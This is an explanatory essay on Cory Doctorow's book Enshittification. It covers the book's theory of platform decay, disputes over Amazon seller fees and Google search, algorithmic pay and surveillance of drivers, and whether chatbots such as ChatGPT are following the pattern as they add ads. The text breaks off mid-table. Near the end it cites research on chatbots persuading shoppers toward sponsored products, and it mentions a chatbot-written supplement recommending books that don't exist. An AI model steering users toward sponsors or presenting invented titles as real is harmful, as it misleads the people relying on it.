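# Cory Doctorow's book "Enshittification" (2025) and its treatment of AI

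## The book's theory of why platforms get worse, and the facts in dispute

*Enshittification* is a book by Cory Doctorow about why large internet services such as Facebook, Amazon and Google Search have become worse for the people who use them. Doctorow is a Canadian-born novelist, journalist and activist who has worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, for more than twenty years. MCD, an imprint of Farrar, Straus and Giroux, published the book in the United States on 7 October 2025, and Verso publishes the British edition.

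The Oxford English Dictionary has found uses of "enshittification" from 2013, but Doctorow made the word common, first in blog posts in 2022 and then in a January 2023 essay that set out the sequence of decay people now quote. The American Dialect Society chose it as word of the year for 2023, and Australia's Macquarie Dictionary did the same for 2024. By then people were applying it to airlines and supermarket checkouts. In the book's introduction, which a bookseller published as *An Excerpt from Enshittification*, Doctorow tells readers to "go nuts" with this loose sense, but he insists that the word also names a theory of how online services decay and why they are doing so now.

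Compact's reviewer called the book "courageous, devastating" but found it jarring that an author so angry about degraded services should invite people to degrade the language. The complaint also matters in practice, because nobody can check the claim that everything is getting worse, but they can check the narrow theory's claims about particular companies. The trade magazine Publishers Weekly did not share the reservation and praised the book as "razor-sharp yet subtly optimistic". The bookseller Porchlight longlisted it for its 2025 business book awards.

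### Four stages, and Facebook's passage through them

A platform, in Doctorow's sense, is a company that stands between users and the businesses that want to reach them. He describes its decline in four steps, quoted in Brooker's *What to do when your internet is beginning to smell* (2025). First the platform treats its users well. Then it abuses them to benefit its business customers. Next it abuses the business customers too and keeps the gains for itself. Finally it becomes a "giant pile of shit". Surplus, the value left over after costs, changes hands along the way. Investors provide the first of it, which the company spends on pleasing users, according to The New Republic's review, *How Much Worse Could the Internet Get?*

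Facebook is the first of the book's four case studies; the others are Amazon, the iPhone and Twitter. NPR's *A theory why the internet is going down the toilet* closely follows Doctorow's account of Facebook. At first, the company said its rival MySpace spied on users, promised not to do the same, and filled people's feeds with things they had asked to see. Once enough people had joined, it began using their data to target advertisements at them. It also pushed excerpts from news publishers into the feeds of people who had never followed them. Advertisers loved the targeting, and publishers came to depend on the traffic.

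Facebook then made its service worse for both, as Doctorow described in his 2024 essay for the Financial Times, *'Enshittification' is coming for absolutely everything*. It cut posts from accounts that users followed to "a homeopathic dose" and filled the space with advertisements and paid-for posts. It charged advertisers more while doing less to stop fraud, so fewer people saw the ads. It hid publishers' posts unless they included longer and longer excerpts of the article, and it charged publishers to "boost" posts to readers who had already signed up for them.

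Meta, Facebook's owner, did not respond when NPR asked for comment. Some of the evidence is weaker than the rest. Matt Lucky, who reviewed the book for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, repeats its story that Procter & Gamble cut a $200 million "programmatic" advertising budget to zero in 2018 and lost no sales. Software places programmatic ads across many websites, so the story is evidence about online advertising generally more than about Facebook. Lucky himself adds a more relevant figure: Meta projected that about 10% of its sales revenue came from scam advertisements.

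Doctorow argues that people stay on worsening platforms because they are locked in by switching costs, the things they would give up by leaving. On a social network, the main loss is contact with the friends who stay, and a few hundred friends will not easily agree on when to leave and where to go. As Brooker reports the argument, people on Twitter like each other but don't like Twitter. Amazon locks people in by having Prime subscribers pay for shipping in advance and by not letting customers who leave take their Amazon e-books and films with them.

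An economist might answer with "revealed preference", the principle that people's choices show what they value. On this view, if people put up with a worse service, it must still be worth it to them. On a podcast of the European Corporate Governance Institute (ECGI), Doctorow rejected that as a sufficient explanation and blamed policy failures. The disagreement is about how much a user's decision to stay proves. It shows that leaving would be worse for the user than the annoyance, but not how large the annoyance is, or whether leaving is inherently hard or the company made it so.

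The 2023 essay ended differently from the book, with the words "Then, they die" after the third step. Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, objected to this before the book came out, based on an extract, in *Cory Doctorow Turned His Word of the Year Into a Whole Book*. He noted that Facebook's user numbers kept growing after the essay appeared, and that the extract placed Amazon in "the terminal stage" even though it is one of the world's most valuable companies and is now profitable. Heer agreed that shopping there "sucks", but argued that plenty of companies treat their customers with contempt and thrive.

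This objection is weaker against the book's four steps than against the essay's, because the book's platforms decay without dying and their users stay trapped. "Terminal" then has to mean the last stage of a sequence, although in the publisher's blurb the platforms still die in the end. The change fits the facts but makes the theory harder to test. Anyone can see whether a company has died, but to distinguish a platform that is bad for everyone from one that people merely grumble about, someone has to measure the quality of the service and find out who gets the money.

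### What used to hold the owners back

Doctorow does not think the people who run these companies have become greedier. In his Current Affairs interview with Doctorow, *Cory Doctorow Explains Why Everything is Getting Shittier*, Alex Skopic recalled the book's image of a boss who comes into the office and pulls as hard as he can on a lever that makes the product worse. For years, other things gummed up the lever. Doctorow focuses on those obstacles because, as he told the magazine, anyone who blames capitalism alone has to explain why Google Search used to be better.

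Open Letters Review's *Enshittification by Cory Doctorow* quotes the book's list of the four restraints: "Competition, regulation, interoperability, and the moral sensibilities of tech workers". Competition gave unhappy users somewhere else to go. Regulation threatened companies with penalties. Interoperability, which Doctorow also calls self-help, let outsiders repair what a company had spoiled, for instance by selling cheap ink for an expensive printer. Printer makers then added digital locks that the law forbids anyone to bypass. Workers' morals mattered because their skills were scarce, and an engineer who could find another job within days could refuse to wreck a product. Tech companies have since laid off workers in the hundreds of thousands, so an engineer who refuses now risks much more.

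The first two restraints depend on each other, and one chapter is titled "The death of competition kills regulation, too". Doctorow argues that a hundred rival firms want different things from a regulator and have a motive to expose each other's false claims. Competition also reduces the profit they might have spent on lobbying. Five firms can agree on a common position, and they have the money to press it. Regulators then go easy on them and may also let them buy the next competitor. Doctorow's example is Facebook's purchase of Instagram. By his account, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that users were leaving Facebook for Instagram and that buying it would recapture them, and the Obama administration let the deal through anyway.

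NPR's writer judged most of this explanation "hardly novel", since it comes down largely to too little competition and too little of the right regulation. That seems right about competition and regulation, which critics of monopoly have long written about. The other two restraints, self-help and workers, are more distinctive. A harder problem for the theory is that investors fund the first stage. A company that sells below cost must eventually raise its prices or cut its service, however many rivals and regulators it faces. Some decline would therefore happen even with all four restraints in place, and the theory has to explain how far it goes and why customers can't escape it.

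### A $100 sale on Amazon

Doctorow says Amazon began by selling goods below cost, subsidising shipping and returns, and running a search engine that put the best match first. This drew shoppers, and merchants followed them. He writes that "junk fees" now take 45 to 51 cents of every dollar a merchant earns there. He told NPR that the numbers come from a 2023 study by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, a research and advocacy group that campaigns against corporate monopolies. The institute's own average for the United States was 45% of sellers' revenue in the first half of 2023, up from 35% in 2020 and 19% in 2014.

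Applied to an average sale of $100, the institute's figures come out as follows.

| Part of the sale | Amount | The institute's view | Amazon's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral fee (commission) | $15 | Required | Required; 15% or less in most categories |
| Advertising | about $7 | Needed to stay visible | Optional |
| Warehousing and shipping | about $23 | Needed to qualify for Prime | Optional |
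| Left for the seller | about $55 | | |

The seller still has to pay for the goods out of the $55. Amazon's spokesperson told NPR that figures like Doctorow's are "false and misleading" because they mix the selling fee with services that some merchants choose to buy, from Amazon or elsewhere. The spokesperson also called talk of junk fees "categorically false". Both sides accept the first $15, so the dispute is about what to call the other $30.

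The institute is more convincing than Amazon on advertising, if its description of the search page is accurate. Amazon turned much of that page into paid listings, and sellers who don't buy them also slip down the unpaid results, because the ranking indirectly favours sponsored products. A merchant can decline to pay, but then few shoppers will see the product. Shipping is less clear. About 90% of the top 10,000 sellers use Amazon's warehouses. The institute says this is because Amazon made it a condition of the Prime badge, without which sales are scarce. But a merchant who left Amazon would still have to store and ship the goods. The institute reports that Amazon charges $3.77 to ship a 13-ounce item sold on its own site and $8.25 for the same item sold elsewhere. The institute is right that this penalises sales on other sites, but it also suggests that the on-site price at least partly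 pays for a real service. It is reasonable to count some of the $23 as money extracted from the seller, even though Amazon calls the charges "optional", but not all of it.

The strongest evidence for lock-in is a memo that the House Judiciary Committee obtained, in which an Amazon executive reported that the number of sellers who left after a fee increase was "nothing significant". More increases followed. Sellers do get something for their money: Fortune (2024) noted that the fees buy small companies access to one of the largest customer bases in the world. Fortune put the fees for hosting, storing and shipping sellers' goods at $140 billion in 2023, about a quarter of Amazon's revenue. (Publishers Weekly wrote that the fees make up "nearly 50%" of Amazon's revenue, which confuses the company's income with the sellers'.)

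Doctorow argues that most merchants' margins are too thin to absorb such fees, so they raise their prices for shoppers. Because Amazon demotes sellers who charge less on other sites, the higher prices spread beyond Amazon. He also cites studies of Amazon's search results, which found that the first result costs on average 29% more than the best match for the search, and that the best match sits seventeen places down. Amazon replied that it does not favour its own products in search and that its value to customers has "only gotten better and better". The first claim does not answer the criticism, because other merchants can also pay for a high position.

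Some of the book's examples are weaker. Doctorow complains that sorting batteries by price puts a four-pack at $3.99 above a 16-pack at $10, even though the 16-pack costs less per battery. Heer answered that bulk discounts work this way everywhere, and that sorting by unit price would bring up an 800-pack costing about $150.

### Did Google make search worse on purpose?

Doctorow accuses Google in the book of deliberately worsening its search results, though Google Search is not one of the four case studies, and he told Current Affairs that there is "hard evidence" for it. He says that by 2019 Google had about 90% of the search market and could hardly grow by winning new users. In his account, Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran the advertising side, proposed making search worse by no longer correcting spelling or looking for "pants" when someone typed "trousers", so that people would have to search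 twice and would see two sets of ads. Ben Gomes, the head of search, said that this would feel "icky", but Doctorow says he lost the argument because users had no rival to turn to.

The evidence comes from the US government's antitrust case against Google. Lawyers questioned Gomes about his emails on 31 October 2023, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) supports part of the story. In February 2019 an advertising executive, Jerry Dischler, declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, because search revenue was weak and the number of searches was growing more slowly than forecast. The next day Gomes wrote that his team was "getting too close to the money" and that he worried "growth is all we are thinking about". In March, after the emergency had ended, Raghavan wrote to him that the year's plan would still need "drastic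 steps on the query side". Gomes drafted an angry reply, saying that Google could raise the number of searches "quite easily in the short term in user-negative ways" and that "the easy ways are almost all bad". Raghavan took over Gomes's job a little over a year later.

Raghavan doesn't propose making results worse in any email read out in that session. Doctorow wrote the dialogue in his version himself. Turning off spelling correction was Gomes's example, and he testified that he had meant it as something Google "would never do". He also believed that he had never sent the draft. He said spelling correction was still running at Google. Gomes was Google's witness and had left search in 2020, so his testimony isn't conclusive, but it contradicts the specific method Doctorow describes.

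Gomes said that he and Raghavan's side then agreed to stop using the raw number of searches as their shared measure of growth. They replaced it with "semantic user needs", which groups similar searches together. Searching for "costume" and then "Halloween costume", for example, counts as one need. A team that made people search twice for the same thing would gain nothing on that measure, although Google could still show ads both times.

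Google has denied the charge more than once. During the trial, its spokesperson Peter Schottenfels said that its ads systems do not affect unpaid results, according to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023). The company later responded at greater length to the technology writer Ed Zitron, who had made a similar accusation based on the same emails. It called his claim that a March 2019 update had rolled back quality protections "baseless speculation" and said that the update, like all such updates, was meant to improve results. Zitron replied in *In Response To Google* that he had written about managers, and that a denial about ads *systems* doesn't cover executives in the ads division who press the search team for more searches. He quoted Dischler asking colleagues for "scrappy tactical tweaks" that would increase queries. This argument is persuasive,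 but his evidence for the rollback is weaker. It consists of observations that sites demoted in 2018 had recovered, and the recovery could have had several causes.

Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia partly supports both sides. Mehta credited Google with having "innovated consistently" and with "the industry's highest quality search engine". The second phrase compares Google with its rivals, and Google could be better than Bing and still worse than it was ten years ago. But Mehta also found that Google holds a monopoly. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from United States v. Google*, a law firm's summary, part of his evidence was an internal study which concluded that the company could lower the quality of search without losing revenue. Doctorow calls companies in this position "too big to care". The court's findings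 support his view that Google could make search worse without losing revenue, but his claim that it did so on purpose is still an inference.

Gomes also testified about what Google does when users can leave more easily. In 2019, when Android phones in the European Union were about to offer people a choice of search engine, Google's managers drew up a plan called "Go Big in Europe". It included marketing and improvements to search in France and Germany, such as football highlights straight after a match. Gomes said that the extra spending was small and that Google was speeding up work it would probably have done anyway. In an earlier deposition, he had conceded that the choice screen made people at Google think about those countries "in a slightly different light".

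## What the book says about AI: software that sets pay and directs work

The book seems to address AI in the third of its four parts, where East Carolina University's library catalogue lists sections on "Uber's algorithmic wage discrimination", "Reverse-centaurs and chickenization" and "Twiddling". But Steven Levy wrote in WIRED in October 2025 that Doctorow "didn't address AI in his book". In his review *Change for the Worse*, the Canadian novelist Sampson (2026) found "no real mention" of AI before page 100 of the 338-page book.

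The disagreement is mostly about what "AI" means. Since chatbots became popular, many people have used the term for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and no heading in the contents mentions that. The three headings concern algorithmic management, the use of software to set workers' pay, assign their tasks and monitor them. Some of this software is AI by any definition, such as a camera system that detects where a driver is looking, but some may be little more than a formula. Levy is right if he meant chatbots, but he overlooked the AI that already sets many people's pay.

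### Two drivers and one trip

*No One Is the Enshittifier of Their Own Story* (Doctorow, 2024) credits Veena Dubal, a law professor who has studied ride-hailing drivers, with coining the term "algorithmic wage discrimination". A company that practises it uses data about each worker to pay people differently for much the same work. "Discrimination" is meant in the economic sense, as in "price discrimination", where a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will bear. With wage discrimination, an employer pays each worker as little as that worker will accept.

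According to The New Republic's retelling of the book, Uber starts making higher offers to drivers who are choosy about rides. Once they respond by accepting more rides, Uber lowers the offers again, steadily but at random moments. In an interview, Democracy Now!'s *"Enshittification" Part 2* (2025), Doctorow added that when a driver accepts a low offer, it becomes the new maximum.

An invented example shows how this could work. Ana and Ben are parked on the same street when a passenger asks for a five-mile ride. Ana has turned down seven of her last ten offers, and Ben has turned down one. The app offers Ana $14 and Ben $11. The passenger pays $22 either way, so the company keeps $8 if Ana drives and $11 if Ben does. Ana likes the higher pay and starts accepting nearly everything. Over the next few weeks, the app cuts her offers for similar trips by 25 cents at a time, never enough at once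 to make her stop driving. After twelve cuts, she gets $11 too.

For a threat to quit to help Ana, she also needs somewhere else to work. Doctorow told Democracy Now! that for 13 years Uber lost 41 cents on every dollar it took in so that it could undersell taxis. In most places, he said, this drove taxi firms and every rival app except Lyft out of business. Drivers then had fewer companies to work for. This is the book's sequence of decay applied to labour. Rides are cheap at first, and drivers' pay falls once the alternatives have gone.

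Unequal offers don't prove the charge by themselves. Offers can also differ because of traffic, the distance to the passenger or a shortage of drivers nearby, and higher pay during a shortage brings more drivers out. The charge is true only if the difference comes from what the company knows about the driver rather than from the trip. Testing this would require comparing many drivers' offers for matching trips at the same moment, but each driver has only their own record, while Uber has the complete one. Doctorow explains how the scheme would work but doesn't establish how much money drivers lose by it.

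Doctorow wrote on his blog that Uber can claim to pay well above the minimum wage while drivers average less than $2.50 an hour. He says Uber publishes what drivers make with a passenger in the car but hides how long they wait for one. A driver who earns $30 in an hour of driving and spends two more hours waiting has made $10 an hour if the waiting counts and $30 if it doesn't. Doctorow is right that waiting time should count, since Uber benefits from having cars nearby. But the average also depends on whether it subtracts fuel and repairs, and on how it treats drivers who wait with two rival apps open. The $2.50 figure is poor evidence about whether Uber tailors its offers to individuals, because drivers could earn that little under a formula that treated them all alike.

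### Twiddling

Doctorow calls the underlying technique "twiddling". He told Democracy Now! that the book describes it as changing a platform's prices, wages, search rankings or recommendations for one user and one interaction at a time. Businesses have always changed their prices, but software makes the changes cheaper and harder for anyone outside the company to notice.

A shopkeeper who wants to charge more for umbrellas in the rain has to go round replacing labels. In Doctorow's example, Walmart could use electronic shelf tags to double the price the minute the rain began. In *Meatspace twiddling*, Doctorow calls the tricks "crude gimmicks" and says the difference is that a company like Uber can repeat them over and over, very quickly. Being able to make changes so easily also helps a company experiment. It can lower pay for a small group of workers, see how many leave, and extend the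 cut to everyone if few do. A review on the education blog Curmudgucation took such experiments to be the main use of AI described in the book, as a way to work out how bad a company can make things without losing customers.

Differences in price are hard to notice because app users see only their own price, whereas a printed price list is the same for everyone. Drivers can discover a difference by comparing screens if they happen to be together and have offers for similar trips. But each offer appears only briefly, and the driver must decide at once. Doctorow mentioned an app called UberCheats that let drivers check whether Uber had paid them for all the miles they drove. The need for such a tool supports his point, since a worker with an ordinary payslip and a fixed rate could do the sum by hand.

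Doctorow's most disturbing example is also one of the least documented. He told Democracy Now! that American hospitals increasingly hire nurses through four large apps, which look up how much credit-card debt a nurse has and offer lower pay to those who owe more, presumably because people in debt are desperate and will take less. He named neither the apps nor a study in the interview. The practice is technically easy, and Doctorow blames weak American privacy law for making the data available, but this shows only that an app could set pay this way, not that any does.

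### The driver under the camera

Besides twiddling, which changes what a job pays, the book uses the term "reverse centaur" to describe what the job is like. In automation theory, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head directing a strong and tireless body. A reverse centaur is a person who assists the machine, doing the physical work it can't do, at the pace it sets.

His usual example is the Amazon delivery driver. A camera in the van watches the driver's face, and the system marks drivers down if their eyes point the wrong way or they open their mouths, because Amazon does not let them sing on the job. Doctorow gave a much fuller account in *Checking in on the state of Amazon's chickenized reverse-centaurs*, published later in the month the book came out. He drew on "Driven Down", a 2025 report by Adrienne Williams, Alex Hanna and Sandra Barcenas of the DAIR Institute,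 an AI research organisation. The researchers interviewed drivers, and Williams had driven for Amazon.

They describe at least nine apps that monitor, score and discipline drivers. Software plans a route with hundreds of stops a day, and no human checks it before the driver has to follow it. The software's mistakes count against the driver. For instance, it groups addresses in the same housing complex into one stop, even when they are far apart. A driver who moves the van closer to the second address loses points for an unauthorised move, and one who walks loses points for taking too long. Drivers report such errors, but the errors stay in the system and the penalties build up day after day.

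Some of the rules conflict with safety. Drivers lose points for braking suddenly and for missing their quota, so they must hurry but never stop short. One driver swerved to avoid an oncoming lorry whose driver had fallen asleep, and his score in an app called Mentor fell from 850 to 650. Another driver's faulty seat-belt sensor recorded more than 80 violations in a single shift. The vans carry cameras that could have cleared both drivers, but "Driven Down" found that managers often discipline people without looking at the footage. Amazon doesn't tell drivers what the Mentor scores mean. Drivers suspect the company fears they would game the scoring if they knew the rules, and Doctorow thinks the drivers are probably right.

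A camera that detects a driver looking at a phone may prevent a death, so a company that sends vans through residential streets has reason to want one. The report's interviews can't be used to estimate how often such cameras prevent crashes or how often the sensors go wrong, because people with bad experiences may have been more willing to talk. The interviews are better evidence of how the system treats errors. A supervisor who saw the lorry would probably not have taken 200 points off the driver for swerving. The safety argument for the camera doesn't justify the penalty if no one reviews the film.

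"Driven Down" also estimates the pay drivers lose by working through lunch. They get an unpaid 30-minute break, but the quota is so high that they can't meet it if they stop. At $20 an hour, someone who works through lunch four days a week loses $40 a week, or almost $2,000 a year. Unpaid lunch breaks are common in American jobs, so only drivers who work through theirs lose pay, and the estimate is an upper figure for someone who works four days a week.

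### Chickenization, or who pays for the van

On paper, these drivers work for small delivery firms, known as DSPs, rather than for Amazon. Doctorow describes the firms' owners as "chickenized", a term labour economists took from the American poultry industry, where three large processors have divided up the country so that most farmers have only one buyer. The processor sells the farmer the chicks and dictates the coop, the feed, the lighting and the vet. The farmer borrows money to pay for it all and learns the price of the birds only when it's time to sell. Processors can also have some farmers try a different feed or lighting schedule without telling them it is a trial. The processor gains from any improvement, but the farmer bears the loss if the birds do worse.

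A DSP owner is in much the same position. The owner borrows to buy vans and fits them with shelves, sensors and cameras to Amazon's specifications. Amazon supplies the training material, can veto the owner's choice of drivers and can end the contract at any time, leaving the owner with loans, garage leases and vans that are useful only for delivering Amazon's parcels. Doctorow argues that this arrangement lets Amazon direct the work while someone else carries the risk and takes the blame. Drivers also bear some of the cost, because when the phones their employer supplies break, they install the monitoring apps on their own phones, which then track them outside working hours too.

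According to Doctorow, Amazon pays DSPs 50 cents a parcel when drivers obey the apps perfectly, and 10 cents or even nothing when they fall short. On a day with 300 parcels, that would be $150 or $30. But a driver on $20 an hour costs at least $160 for an eight-hour shift, so a DSP with those numbers would lose money even on a perfect day. Either the vans carry many more parcels or the per-parcel rate is only part of what Amazon pays. Doctorow's main point holds either way, because losing four-fifths of the payment gives the owner a strong reason to enforce Amazon's rules.

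By October 2025 the US National Labor Relations Board had brought a case in California to have Amazon declared a joint employer of the drivers. Doctorow thinks that if the board wins, drivers will be able to sue Amazon itself over unfair labour practices.

### Slop, layoffs and superintelligence

"AI slop", the common name for worthless machine-made text and images, comes up in much of the writing about the book. Verso's publicity copy lists it among the things "drowning the internet". Brooker uses the phrase for junk in social media feeds, and the reviewer for The New Republic uses it too. Current Affairs' *Why the Internet is Turning to Shit* complains of AI-written imitations of real books on Amazon. These are all the publisher's or the reviewers' words, and none of these sources quotes Doctorow on the subject. The reviews give no grounds for crediting the book with an explanation of why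 platforms tolerate slop, though its theory could easily be applied to the question, because a company whose users can't leave has little reason to clean up.

The quoted passages about tech workers also don't show that Doctorow blames AI in the book for their lost bargaining power. Current Affairs quotes him as writing that "tech has resolved its labor scarcity problem". A few lines later its reviewer says, without quoting the book, that the industry is increasingly replacing those workers with AI. Nelson, in *Disenshittify U*, also quotes the book on engineers' lost bargaining power, but his comments on generative AI are his own.

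Doctorow had made that argument in a May 2025 post, *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers*, which discussed a New York Times report on programmers at Amazon. The programmers described going from writing code to checking AI-written code, under quotas they could not meet without AI. Amazon says it treats AI as an assistant for its programmers. Doctorow answers that nobody had to order them to use it once the quotas were high enough. He also argues that AI's coding mistakes are especially hard to spot because they look like what a reader expects, and that the human checker is there mainly to take the blame. His claim about mistakes will weaken as the tools improve, but his point about quotas will still hold, because managers can raise the quotas too.

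The book appears to say little or nothing about AI catastrophe, the idea that a very capable system might escape human control and do enormous harm. No heading refers to it. In the introduction, Doctorow names the century's dangers as "climate collapse, genocide, authoritarianism, and economic chaos". Sampson accuses Doctorow of neglecting "existential threats" from technology companies, but Sampson means disinformation, surveillance and the environmental harm from AI.

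Doctorow has expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe elsewhere. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), he mocks "outlandish scenarios" in which a chatbot wakes up and turns everyone into paperclips. In his 2026 book on AI, he compares hoping that larger language models will lead to superintelligence to expecting a horse to give birth to a locomotive, according to *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur Belongs Inside AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

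### Who controls the software

Doctorow's emphasis on pay and surveillance implies that the harm depends more on who controls the software than on how capable it is. In the September 2025 post he compares two writers who used AI, himself and a freelancer. Doctorow had forgotten which podcast a remark came from, so he ran a transcription model on his laptop over 30 hours of audio, searched the text and checked the quotation against the recording. He had chosen the tool and worked at his own pace. The freelancer produced nearly all of a 64-page summer supplement for Hearst, work that would once have occupied dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. He used a chatbot, his workload made checking its output impossible, and the supplement recommended books that don't exist.

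The comparison isn't quite fair, because finding a quotation is easier than writing a supplement. A clearer example in the book is the apps that Indonesian motorbike taxi riders commission for themselves, known as *tuyul*, or "little devils". These are no more sophisticated than the taxi company's app, but they serve the riders who use them. The company's app offers passengers at a railway station only to riders who are right in front of it when the train arrives, which is the most dangerous place to wait. One *tuyul* app reports a false location so that riders can park round the corner.

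The software's capability matters more than this argument allows. No employer could have afforded to pay someone to watch every driver's eyes all day, but image recognition made this monitoring affordable. Amazon's programmers escaped such treatment for years because their work was hard to measure and they were hard to replace. Better AI makes their work easier to measure and makes them easier to replace. If Doctorow is right about how employers use their power, more capable software lets them treat more workers this way, even when the software's owners and their motives stay the same.

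## Whether AI chatbots follow the same pattern

Levy's WIRED article discusses chatbots, which the book leaves out. He thinks they serve their users well now, which would put them in the first of Doctorow's four stages. He also thinks they could decline if companies sold advertisers a place in the answers, raised prices, or broke their promises about users' data.

Doctorow answered that chatbots never reached the good stage. He also argued that the models are so opaque that a company can make them worse without users knowing, and that the industry's "terrible economics" will make companies degrade them early.

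Readers can check both views against the theory's conditions. Users must get something worth staying for, rivals must be weak, leaving must be hard, and the company must start taking value back. The company must also run a platform in Doctorow's sense. A company that earns all its money from subscriptions has no business customers to favor over its users, but it gains some as soon as it sells advertisements.

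### What users get

Some of the best evidence concerns programmers. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output by merged pull requests, which are accepted changes to its code. Output barely changed after the request, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, kept rising with practice, and had roughly doubled by April 2026. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain, and developers did not later reverse a larger share of the changes. The researchers treat the result as an upper bound because the company did not limit its staff's use of AI.

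*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised the number of code changes they saved by up to 180%, but the number of releases by only 30%. In four app marketplaces, the economists found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. They think people still have to do other steps in the work, and that these steps slow down the rest.

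Even 30% more releases is a real gain, so Doctorow is wrong about programmers if he means that the tools have never been useful. But the tools may help employers without making programmers' jobs any better. In the study by He and colleagues, each reviewer had about twice as many changes to check, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Amazon's programmers have made similar complaints.

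For the general public, the main evidence is how many people use chatbots. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. Heavy use is stronger evidence of a service's value when people can easily replace it than when it is a social network they find hard to leave. On WNYC Studios' podcast *It's Not Just You*, Doctorow said that people search with AI because Google has become so bad, and that AI search is "only good in comparison". But users can only choose among the services available to them, so by his own account they are getting something better than Google.

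Chatbots could also get worse in the way Doctorow predicts, but without anyone wanting them to. According to a summary by UMass Amherst (2025), Ethan Zuckerman, who teaches public policy, argued in an October 2025 column that chatbots may decline as search engines did unless developers take more care over how they interpret human feedback and use it in their models.

### Rivals and the cost of leaving

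Chatbot companies have strong rivals, unlike the monopolists in the book. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on standard tests of AI ability falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test, the level of performance and the method.

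Users can also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best ones that fit on a home computer's graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Most people will never install one, but a small company can run one and sell access to it. If a leading company ruined its chatbot, its users could get something like last year's quality elsewhere for very little money.

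Cheap rivals may also make the decline start sooner. A company whose best model will soon be worth a fraction of its price has to keep paying for new ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. Costs this high give a company a reason to look for extra money early, as Doctorow predicts, though its rivals limit how badly it can treat people in the process.

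Someone who leaves a chatbot gives up much less than someone who leaves Facebook, because no friends stay behind and a question that works in one chatbot will usually work in another. Personal agents could change this. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that the company had opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Someone who switches to another company's agent has to reconnect those accounts and teach the new agent their habits. That is inconvenient but shouldn't stop many people from switching, at least while the accounts work with any agent. A bigger danger may be that people who let an agent shop for them stop seeing the alternatives, and so never learn they have a reason to leave.

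### Advertising in ChatGPT

Paid placement had already begun when Levy wrote. Google put ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries of search results, on desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Three months after Levy's article, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that it planned to show labelled ads below ChatGPT's answers. The ads would appear for American adults on the free tier and on Go, an $8-a-month subscription, but not near topics such as health or politics. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would never sell users' data to advertisers, and that it would always offer a way to avoid ads. It began testing the ads on 9 February, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

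The programme quickly grew to tens of thousands of advertisers by the end of August, when OpenAI was earning from ads at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT works on a reply, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026).

OpenAI chooses the ads with a separate system, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find possible ads. A language model then interprets the chat and proposes candidates. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) adds that the system tracks what the user wants over several messages and runs an auction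 among advertisers. Someone who asks for recipes might see an ad for a grocery delivery service, but the advertiser doesn't influence the recipes.

Levy's fears have therefore come true only in part. Advertisers can pay to appear beside an answer but not in it. Americans also got a cheaper option, because OpenAI extended its $8 subscription to the United States on the day it announced the ads. But OpenAI now uses more of what people tell ChatGPT to target ads. In January, OpenAI planned to match ads to the current conversation. By August, its ad system could also draw on a person's wider use of ChatGPT, depending on their country and settings. This doesn't break the January promises, since users can turn personalisation off.

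The ad revenue is still small. A billion dollars a year is less than a dollar per weekly user, and OpenAI's total revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. But OpenAI has reasons to want more. In April it expected to make $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*, but at August's rate the last four months of the year would bring in only about $330 million. It also faces pressure to justify an $852 billion valuation before it goes public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its ad business has already hit $1B in annualized revenue* (2026).

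OpenAI reported in March, in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that by its own measures the ads had not affected consumer trust and people dismissed few of them. Only two of the 48 people who answered an April 2025 survey for *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found ads in chatbot answers acceptable, but the survey was tiny and came before ChatGPT had ads.

Some business customers have complained too. Days before OpenAI announced the $1 billion figure, advertising agencies said on LinkedIn that they weren't seeing results, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026). OpenAI responded by citing an online retailer whose ads had brought in three times what they cost. The ad product may not work very well yet. The complaints don't show that OpenAI has reached the stage of abusing its business customers, because these advertisers can still take their money elsewhere.

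### When the chatbot does the selling

OpenAI's promise to keep ads out of the answers matters because chatbots are good at selling. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored one 20% of the time.

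| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting sponsored books |
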